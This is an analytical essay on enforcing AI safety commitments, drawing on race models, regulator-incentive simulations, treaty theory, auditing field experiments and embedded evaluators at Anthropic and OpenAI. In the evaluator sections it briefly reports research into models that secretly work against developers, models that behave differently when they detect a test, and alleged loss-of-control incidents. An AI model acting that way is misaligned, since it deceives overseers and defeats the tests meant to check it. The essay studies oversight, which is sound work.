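In a single round of the original prisoner's dilemma, trust makes no difference, because cheating earns 1 more than complying even if a developer is certain that its rival will comply. Building trust helps only when penalties, fear or repeated dealings have already made it worthwhile to comply if the rival does. Trust can then grow by itself, because a company that shows it is complying gives its rivals a reason to comply too, but distrust can spread in the same way.

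Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from being first, don't cut safety to almost nothing. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have kept safety above a minimum level in older industries. AI companies faced no comparable minimum when the paper was written.

The argument applies only if being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers in other industries often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. For simplicity, they also treat companies as either cooperating or defecting, and assume that companies choose deliberately and can see what their rivals do. A real company could underinvest in safety without realising it. Treating the race as a single round probably makes the analysis too pessimistic, since repeated dealings help cooperation. But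 they add that very rapid AI progress may make the race more like a single round, giving developers less reason to cooperate, and could outpace regulation and liability.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-time race between teams building AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works well and a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. All teams have the same level of enmity, which is how much they mind losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

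They then worked out the equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what teams know. In equilibrium, no team could do better by changing its own level of safety. The table applies their formulas to a race with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
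| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes this race more dangerous because it lets teams see when a gamble is worthwhile. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to take such a gamble. But when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Halving enmity also lowers the risk, from 42% to 23% in the two-team race with full information.

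This is compatible with the finding that fast detection helps cooperation, because the two results concern different information. Developers cooperate more easily when they know whether their rivals are keeping the rule, but they may take more risks when they know how far their rivals have got. An evaluator working inside a developer could in principle report on compliance without revealing progress, but this would be difficult in practice. The precautions a model needs depend on what it can do, so a report that a developer has adopted its strictest measures would reveal something about what its next model can do.

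Nobody can measure μ or enmity on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts for real companies. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out penalties, agreements and second chances, so their model can't show whether a rule would work. It does suggest that being several months ahead could make a developer safer, and that publishing frequent comparisons of rival models might have a downside.

### Promises that bind only those who make them

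Voluntary accords raise the question of what happens to developers that refuse to sign. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers work towards a large prize over about 100 rounds. Working safely costs money, while working unsafely is free and faster by a factor s. However, an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

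The method is evolutionary game theory, which follows a population of players who tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than calculating the best choice for a perfectly rational player. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. If the chance of disaster is above 78%, developers learn to work safely without any rule. Below 33%, they work unsafely and are better off as a group for it. Between these levels, they would be better off as a group if they all worked safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway.

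Punishing all unsafe work helps in the middle range but can discourage useful risk-taking when the danger is low. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise to work safely. If a developer breaks that promise, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Developers that never promised are not punished.

A developer that refuses to promise loses the advantage it hoped to gain by cutting corners, because its rival cuts corners too. The most successful promisers work safely only with partners that also promise. In the middle range, safe work became much more common than without any rule, and unsafe work still prevailed where the danger was low. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

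Punishment has to set the cheat back a lot and the partner who punishes only a little. When it slowed both equally, some developers made the promise and broke it. Others kept their own promises but left the punishing to someone else, which is another kind of free-riding. This is a problem for the White House accord, under which companies are supposed to police each other. A company that accuses a rival may lose time, goodwill and perhaps a lawsuit, while every other signatory benefits.

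The favourable results rest on generous assumptions. Han and colleagues assume that cheating is always noticed, so the lag that causes trouble in the repeated prisoner's dilemma never arises. They also count only the developers' gains and losses when judging what is best for the group. With s at 1.5, unsafe work counts as beneficial in their model even when the chance of disaster is 30%. That may be reasonable if a disaster means a failed product, but not if it could kill people outside the race. Counting harm to outsiders would shrink the range in which leaving non-signatories alone is a good idea.

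### When enforcement collapses

An enforcer that bears the cost of inspections and disputes may also prefer to do nothing. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. In the model, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt the system, even if the regulators don't enforce the rules. Enforcement costs them money and brings in no extra funding, so they learn not to enforce.

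Raising the penalty for developers doesn't help, because nobody imposes it. If unsafe AI is still useful enough, people adopt it and developers cut corners on safety, but nobody adopts it if it does users more harm than good.

Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers works for a while. With the numbers Alalawi and colleagues chose for one set of simulations, and if everyone adopts the system, regulators gain from enforcing only when more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once regulators start enforcing, fewer developers are unsafe. Regulators then lose their incentive to enforce, and unsafe development returns. In some simulations this cycle repeated indefinitely.

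The more stable solution depended on users who refused to adopt AI unless the regulator had a good record, so a regulator that stopped enforcing would lose its funding. This worked when enforcement cost the regulator 0.5 and adoption brought it 4, but failed when enforcement cost 5. Users also need reliable information about regulators, and in the model, they get this at no cost. The pressure comes entirely from people who use AI, so it may do little about accidents that mainly harm people who don't use it.

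The same problem affects private regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a market in which companies must hire a private regulator, and compares two ways for the government to pay those regulators. Good inspection tools cost a regulator 1 more than poor ones, and the government offers a payment of 1.2. Companies can see which tools their regulator has, and behave well only if the tools are good.

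Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch leads them to stop investing in good tools. Good tools deter cheating, so a regulator that has them catches nobody, receives no bounty and ends up with a payoff of −1, compared with 0 for a regulator with poor tools. Once regulators stop investing, companies go back to cutting corners.

The alternative is to pay every regulator 1.2 and take the money back if it misses unsafe behaviour. A regulator with good tools then ends up with 0.2 and one with poor tools ends up with nothing, so it is worth investing in good tools. In simulations, many but not all regulators invested. When companies were unsafe whatever their regulator did, even good tools missed some violations, and the payment no longer covered the cost of the tools.

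For opt-in certification, this suggests that certifiers should lose fees or licences when they approve a developer that broke the rules. But someone has to discover the violations that certifiers miss, and Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need its own capacity to monitor AI companies. This could be cheaper than inspecting every developer, since occasional checks might be enough, but the government would have to be able to recognise unsafe development.

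Public regulators face a milder version of this problem. New York's developer fees will cover the running costs of its AI office, but a fee that stays the same whether or not the office enforces gives it no reason to enforce. Officials may care about their work, their reputations or the next election, but these models don't include those motives.

Journalists can check on both developers and regulators, but investigations cost money too. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) added commentators who can either investigate before advising users or guess. Their reputation depends on whether their advice is correct. When Balabanova and colleagues assumed that commentators always reported the facts about developers, users could avoid unsafe products and developers became safer without formal enforcement.

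When commentators could choose whether to investigate, the result depended on how much an investigation cost. Suppose a guess is wrong half the time, a correct report earns 1 and a mistake loses 1. An investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile only if more than half of users follow the advice. One that costs 5 isn't worthwhile even if a correct report earns 5 and every user follows the advice. When the rewards for accuracy and the penalties for error are small, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. The model assumes that a commentator who investigates always learns the truth, but a journalist without access to a developer's training records may not.

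All four of these evolutionary studies share an author, Han, and much of their structure, so their agreement is weaker support than four independent results would be. They also model dozens or hundreds of players that copy one another, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers with large strategy departments. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may plan ahead instead of imitating their peers. The models are more useful for finding badly designed incentives than for predicting how often developers will comply.

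### Agreements between states

States have to enforce agreements without any government above them. Koonin argues that they comply when doing so requires little sacrifice and otherwise defect. The main example is climate policy, where countries signed agreements at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris and then missed, revised or abandoned their targets. Koonin attributes this to the costs of cutting emissions falling immediately on identifiable groups at home, while the benefits are distant and shared with other countries.

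Koonin expects AI to be harder still, because a country that slows down gives up military advantages as well as income. Doctors, farmers and software developers would also press their governments to let development continue. Koonin also thinks outsiders could see whether open democracies were complying but would struggle to check closed authoritarian states, so the restraint would fall on the wrong countries.

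Countries do cooperate on AI to some extent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes continuing international work on AI development that includes the United States and China, and the agreement countries reached at the Bletchley summit in 2023. But neither required a country to give up much, so both are consistent with Koonin's claim.

The claim is also hard to test unless we can judge whether a commitment is "cheap" without looking at whether it was kept. In Koonin's account of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation succeeded only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. Those states may still have lost a lot by giving up the bomb, but the pressure meant they would have lost more by keeping it. So we have to compare what a state loses by complying with what it would lose by defecting, as we do for a company.

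A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) showed that such a treaty can attract many countries only when full cooperation would achieve little more than having no treaty.

A simple example shows why. Suppose ten identical countries can each practise restraint, and each unit is worth 1 to every country. A country that practises q units loses q²/2. Without a treaty, each country practises one unit and ends up with 9.5. If all ten join and do what is best for the group, each practises ten units and ends up with 50. But if one country leaves and the other nine do what is best for the nine of them, the country that left gets 81.5.

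The nine could threaten to scrap the treaty if anyone left. But doing so would cut their payoffs from 41.5 to 9.5, so a country thinking of leaving has little reason to believe them. In this example, no group larger than three is stable, and the three members get 11.5 each, barely more than with no treaty.

This supports Koonin's doubts about ambitious worldwide treaties, but the number of countries matters as well as the cost. If the example had only two countries, both would stay in, because if one left, the other would halve its restraint and the one that left would end up with 1.5 instead of 2. So while the United States and China control most frontier development, an agreement between them might be more stable than the climate record suggests. It would become less stable as other countries caught up.

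AI is harder than the example, in which each country cares only about its own payoff, not about getting ahead of a rival, and can see what the others do. A state that expects a lasting military lead from cheating is closer to the developer in the prisoner's dilemma whose prize has risen from 4 to 10. It would keep the agreement only if the other side could detect cheating before the lead became permanent.

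Treaty designers can also penalize countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did by restricting trade with non-members. Countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to states outside an AI agreement. That would work only while those states had no other source, and Koonin points out that countries have evaded earlier export controls by buying through third countries or developing the technology themselves.

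## Field experiments on inspection and auditing

Economic models of compliance must assume how often someone detects a violation and reports it honestly. In a few older industries, researchers have studied this directly by comparing companies randomly assigned stricter checks with similar companies that were not. If the two groups behave differently, the checks are probably the reason.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

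In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily must have a private firm audit them every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as companies generally do when they need an accountant or a credit rating. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator tried a different arrangement.

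Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit.
- They had independent engineers return unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
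- In the second year, they paid according to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The repeat readings confirmed this. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

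About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit was 30 and the average was 191. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

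However, the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. In the condition C ≤ pF + L, honest audits raised p, the chance of getting caught, but this changed behaviour only where the penalty F was large. A few extremely dirty plants also accounted for part of the measured fall in pollution, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

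Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped as soon as it began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The result can't be explained by more honest auditing firms joining the scheme, because the same firms reported more truthfully at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain it either, since pay rose by 21,000 rupees on average, while doing the work properly added about 26,000 to an auditor's costs.

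Under both systems, about 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year. Two years may also be too short to see whether auditors would eventually have learned to collude with the engineers who re-checked their work.

Under the old system, the regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules did little good while nobody checked the auditors' readings.

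### Inspections that saved employers money

Government inspectors can also check companies directly. California's workplace-safety agency picks some employers for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected employers had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

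This design is slightly weaker than Gujarat's because the researchers chose the comparison workplaces by matching. But as the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* explains, they compared changes over time at both sets of workplaces, so lasting differences between the sets should matter less. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of fines from that of an expert pointing out a dangerous machine.

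If employers really saved money, many of them had been passing up precautions that were in their own interest. So a company may fail to comply even when complying would save it money, because nobody there has looked closely enough to notice. Inspection can then work partly by informing the company, and even an inspector who can impose only weak penalties may do some good.

That is encouraging for AI, but only for some harms. Injured workers cost their employer money through compensation claims, so the employer gains from preventing injuries. A developer whose model harms outsiders may never pay for most of the damage, so it would have less reason than the employer to act when an inspector pointed out a danger.

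### Buyers who want a receipt

Both experiments relied on officials or researchers to check companies. Value-added tax comes closer to a system in which private parties enforce a rule out of financial self-interest.

Suppose a wholesaler in Chile, where the tax is 19%, sells cloth to a tailor for $100 plus $19 in tax. The tailor sells the finished clothes for $200 plus $38 in tax. The tailor owes the government $38 minus the $19 already paid to the wholesaler, but can subtract the $19 only with a receipt. The tailor therefore insists on a receipt, which leaves evidence of the wholesaler's sale. The tailor's customers can't reclaim the tax, so they don't have this reason to ask for a receipt and might accept a discount to go without one.

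*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested whether this paper trail deters evasion, using two randomised experiments with more than 400,000 Chilean companies. In one, the tax authority warned randomly chosen companies that it would monitor them more closely. The warning had less effect on sales to other companies, which leave a paper trail, than on sales to final consumers. This suggests that the paper trail was already deterring companies from hiding those sales.

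The other experiment tested whether enforcement spreads between companies. The authority told some companies suspected of evasion that it would audit them, and J-PAL's *The Role of the VAT for Tax Enforcement* reports that their suppliers then paid more tax too.

Pomeranz randomised the warnings but not the paper trail. Sales to companies and to consumers may differ in other ways, so the evidence for the paper trail is good but a little less direct than the evidence for the warnings. Buyers' receipts also mattered as evidence because a tax authority had the power to audit and punish.

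Shoppers have no tax to reclaim, so the Brazilian state of São Paulo paid them to ask for receipts. From 2007, it returned part of the sales tax to shoppers whose receipts included their taxpayer number, and entered them in lotteries. Shoppers could check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it had not.

Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, studied this programme as a natural experiment, which uses a change that someone else made for other reasons. Naritomi compared retailers with wholesalers, which sell mainly to businesses and so were less affected by the rewards. The study estimated that the programme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21% over four years, and that tax revenue rose by 9.3% even after subtracting the rewards. Shops were not assigned to the programme at random, so these estimates assume that retail and wholesale sales would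 have followed similar paths without it.

São Paulo also avoided a problem in Bova and colleagues' model of private regulators, where a bounty for catching cheats disappears once good inspection deters cheating. São Paulo rewarded shoppers for asking for a receipt, whether or not the shop was honest, so they still had a reason to ask after shops started to comply.

Ordinary record-keeping was enough in both places because a sale has a definite price that the buyer knows without investigating, the tax authority can compare the buyer's record with the seller's, and the law states exactly how much tax is due. The buyer and seller could agree to lie, but VoxDev, in a review of tax research, cites an argument by Kleven and colleagues that such agreements become harder to keep up as more employees and business partners know the truth.

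A few facts about AI development are also recorded by two parties. A developer that rents computing power gets a bill, and the cloud company keeps a copy, so an official could compare the two to check whether a training run might have crossed a compute threshold. This works less well for a developer that owns its data centres. And no customer or supplier automatically receives a record of whether a model is safe. Employees come closest to having one, so protecting whistleblowers resembles the receipt system more than most other AI policies do. Unlike shoppers in São Paulo, though, employees who report a problem often risk their careers.

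### Certifiers that depend on their clients

Opt-in certification would give AI developers private auditors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out one version, in which government-authorised certifiers could protect developers from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. The original bill had the state's Attorney General authorise certifiers for three years at a time and gave the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Fathom, a non-profit that supports the idea, calls such certifiers independent verification organisations. The bill did not pass in 2025.

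Developers would have a reason to join, since lawsuits are expensive and hard to predict. But the protection reduces L, which supplies nearly all of an American developer's incentive to be careful. A strict certifier could more than make up for that lost incentive, but a lenient one would leave the public worse off than no certification would, because the developer would have given up little in exchange for the protection.

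One objection to Ball's proposal is that developers would choose and pay their certifiers, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. The main safeguard is that the government could withdraw authorisation from a certifier that overlooked violations, and the developers it had certified would then lose their protection. This gives developers some reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. But Gujarat's regulator could also strike off auditors, and about 29% of the auditors' readings were still false.

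Whether this threat would work depends on how often the government re-checks certificates and how many clients a certifier has. Suppose that each client pays the same fee, and that a client leaves for good if the certifier fails it. Failing one developer then costs the certifier one client. Passing it wrongly costs the certifier all N of its clients, but only if the government re-checks that certificate, which happens with probability q. Honesty pays when:

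qN ≥ 1

At Gujarat's re-check rate of 20%, a certifier would need at least five clients. There are only about five frontier developers, so one certifier would need all of them. But a government might hesitate to withdraw that certifier's authorisation, because doing so would remove the whole industry's legal protection at once. If one certifier had three clients and another had two, the government would need to re-check at least 33% of the first certifier's certificates and 50% of the second's.

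If someone other than the developer assigns the certifier, the certifier has little to gain from leniency because it can't lose a client by failing it. Even occasional re-checks may then be enough, as long as developers don't offer bribes. This is why Duflo and colleagues see their changes as complementary. Re-checks alone would do little if auditors could still win business by being lenient, and assigning auditors would not work on its own if the fee didn't cover the cost of the audit.

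For AI, a government could collect a fee from every developer, pay certifiers from the common fund, and have a second team repeat some of the certifiers' tests. Assigning certifiers strictly at random might be wasteful with so few developers, because a certifier needs time to learn how each one works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients. They also note that auditors may protect their reputations better in markets with only a few firms, but that even very concentrated American markets have not kept reports reliable without oversight.

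Re-checking audits would be harder for AI than for pollution. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same methods, typically about ten days later. If their readings were consistently lower or higher than an auditor's, the auditor was probably at fault. Two competent teams using different tests might disagree about whether an AI model is safe. There is no agreed standard for deciding which team is right, so a government would have to set one before it could pay certifiers for accuracy.

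### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason.

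METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes as the first phase of a longer programme. Each organisation has its own task:

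- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

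The terms of the two most detailed arrangements differ in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can see | Most of what internal risk teams see | Material relevant to four agreed claims |
| Which staff it can talk to | Staff in general, except about restricted subjects | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
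| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Whether the evaluator can object publicly | Yes, without revealing what the company removed | Yes, by explaining how removals affect its conclusions |
| Who decides to publish | METR, with no company veto | Apollo, with limits on what employees tell it |

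OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

The rule on what employees say may matter most. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI therefore has some control over both its own account and what its employees can add to it, whereas the buyer's record in Chile was useful because the seller did not control it.

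Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees may also be cautious because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over sharing information. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

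OpenAI made some useful concessions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it agreed not to withhold data just because it might look bad, although it can still withhold data for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. But thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which a conventional auditor would check first.

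Both companies still choose their own evaluators. There is no central fund like Gujarat's, though money may be less of a problem for METR than it was for Gujarat's auditors. METR's *Updates* announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Goodfire's independence is less clear, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

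METR depends on developers for access instead. If Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew that access, METR could keep its funding but lose the ability to do much of its work. An evaluator in this position might soften a report to keep its access. METR does not seem to have done so yet, since its October review of Anthropic's risk report was openly critical. But Anthropic had strong public reasons to tolerate criticism that month, and might have fewer later.

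Negotiations over publication suggest that outside pressure matters. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, weeks after promising evaluators independence. Anthropic's position had reportedly softened by October 8, and it announced METR's terms a week later. Anthropic said this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

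The companies also discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks but make re-checks harder, because few organisations have the skills to evaluate frontier models, and a team already working at another developer couldn't repeat the first team's work. METR's agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that developers can manage the risk of leaks without such a ban on whole organisations. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

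### Disasters too rare to count

In Gujarat, truthful reports changed plants' behaviour because a regulator would act on them. It had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Better evaluation of AI developers would achieve less in California, where the fines are too small to justify the $200 million safeguard even with perfect auditors. It could matter more in the EU, where doubling a 10% chance of detection would make the safeguard worth buying.

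Experiments like these can't measure the effect of inspection on disasters that almost never happen. The California researchers could detect a 9% fall in injuries because injuries are common. If each AI developer had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and inspections halved it, researchers with 409 developers in each group would expect about 0.4 catastrophes a year without inspections and 0.2 with them, so in most years the groups would not differ. With only five developers, they would expect one catastrophe every 200 years even without inspections.

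The experiments also dealt with harms that people could measure. An engineer in Gujarat could compare a reading with a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air. One claim Apollo is assessing is that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, and no instrument can measure that. Paying evaluators from a central fund would make them more willing to report what they find, but would not help them find something they don't know how to test for.

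Companies can also prepare for tests they know about in advance. Plants in Gujarat knew when auditors would visit and could run their pollution controls that day. An AI developer could prepare for a test in the same way, and a model might do so without the developer's knowledge. UA.News mentions earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showing that models may behave differently when they detect a test. Unannounced inspections, which can catch a factory that cleans up for auditors, may therefore miss a model that can tell a test from ordinary use.

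Researchers could still run useful experiments on less serious failures. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI had 80 incidents involving a loss of control. If true, that is enough incidents to count. A developer could randomly assign stricter outside monitoring to some of its internal projects and compare how often their AI agents broke the rules. The experiment might show within months whether monitoring prevents small failures. The results would apply to catastrophes only if catastrophes have similar causes, an assumption Trout also has to make about insurance.

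## Statistical studies of voluntary industry programmes

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary safety programme, so researchers can't measure its effect simply by comparing members with non-members, as they could if members were chosen at random. Suppose that some chemical companies are already cutting their pollution by 8% a year and others by 2%, and that a new programme has no effect on anyone. If only the first group joins, the programme will seem to speed up progress by 6 percentage points a year. If only the second group joins, it will seem to slow progress by the same amount. The direction of this selection bias is hard to guess in advance, since a company may join to publicise a good record or to hide a bad one.

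Timing can also make a programme look more effective than it is. A company that joins after an unusually bad year would probably have done better the next year anyway. And when a whole industry is getting cleaner, a programme's members are likely to improve whether or not the programme has any effect. Such a trend may have exaggerated the apparent success of the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, recount that an early study credited the programme with significant reductions, but that Vidovic and Khanna later argued that the effect vanished once they allowed for changes over time.

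### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made every member adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

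The codes required companies to set up procedures but let them choose their own targets. Members had to keep reducing waste and releases, but by no particular amount, so a company could satisfy the code by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

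King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories have had to report their emissions since 1987, to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies until 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's pollution with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

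The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more than other companies of similar size in the same lines of business.

After joining, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by about 6% of a standard deviation a year. King and Lenox then used fixed effects, a method that compares each company only with itself at other times and so removes any permanent difference between companies. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This second estimate depends only on companies that joined or left during the study, and there were few of them, since membership rose only from 130 to 160 in six years. So we can be fairly confident that members didn't improve faster, but much less confident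 that the programme slowed them down.

King and Lenox also found that non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points in 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. One possible explanation is that the programme drew the attention of activists and regulators to the companies outside it. If so, a comparison with non-members would understate the programme's benefits. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could have presented the programme as a success without lying.

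### A stronger test of the same programme

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but have no other effect on pollution at the plant.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local politicians in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If pollution at the Louisiana plant then differs from pollution at similar plants outside the programme, membership is the likely cause.

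"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sampled plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled out more than three years of average progress.

The method assumes that what Dow does in New Jersey doesn't directly affect Louisiana. If engineers copied cleaner methods from one plant to the other, the true effect of membership would be even worse than the estimate. But if Dow spent its pollution budget in New Jersey and had less for Louisiana, the estimate would wrongly count the shortfall as an effect of the programme. The size of the estimated effect also depends on the sample and method. In the earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution relative to each plant's workforce, most estimates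 showed no average effect and some showed an increase of 7% to 9%. No average estimate in either version shows a benefit from the programme.

According to the draft, some of the data behind King and Lenox's study may also be unreliable. They estimated how plants grew or shrank partly from each plant's self-reported change in production. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors make a real effect harder to detect, which is another reason to interpret the study's fixed-effects result cautiously.

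King and Lenox had suggested that a company might pollute more after promising to pollute less because membership works as a kind of insurance. A member that faces a lawsuit can argue that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders find it harder to pick out the worst companies when all have signed the same codes. In the condition C ≤ pF + L, membership reduces L, so members have less reason to prevent pollution.

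### Why bad companies join

This kind of insurance is worth most to the companies most likely to need it. The table gives a made-up example with one clean company and one dirty one. Joining costs 6 in fees and paperwork. If the programme checks its members and expels those that fail, the dirty company must also spend 20 on cleaning up.

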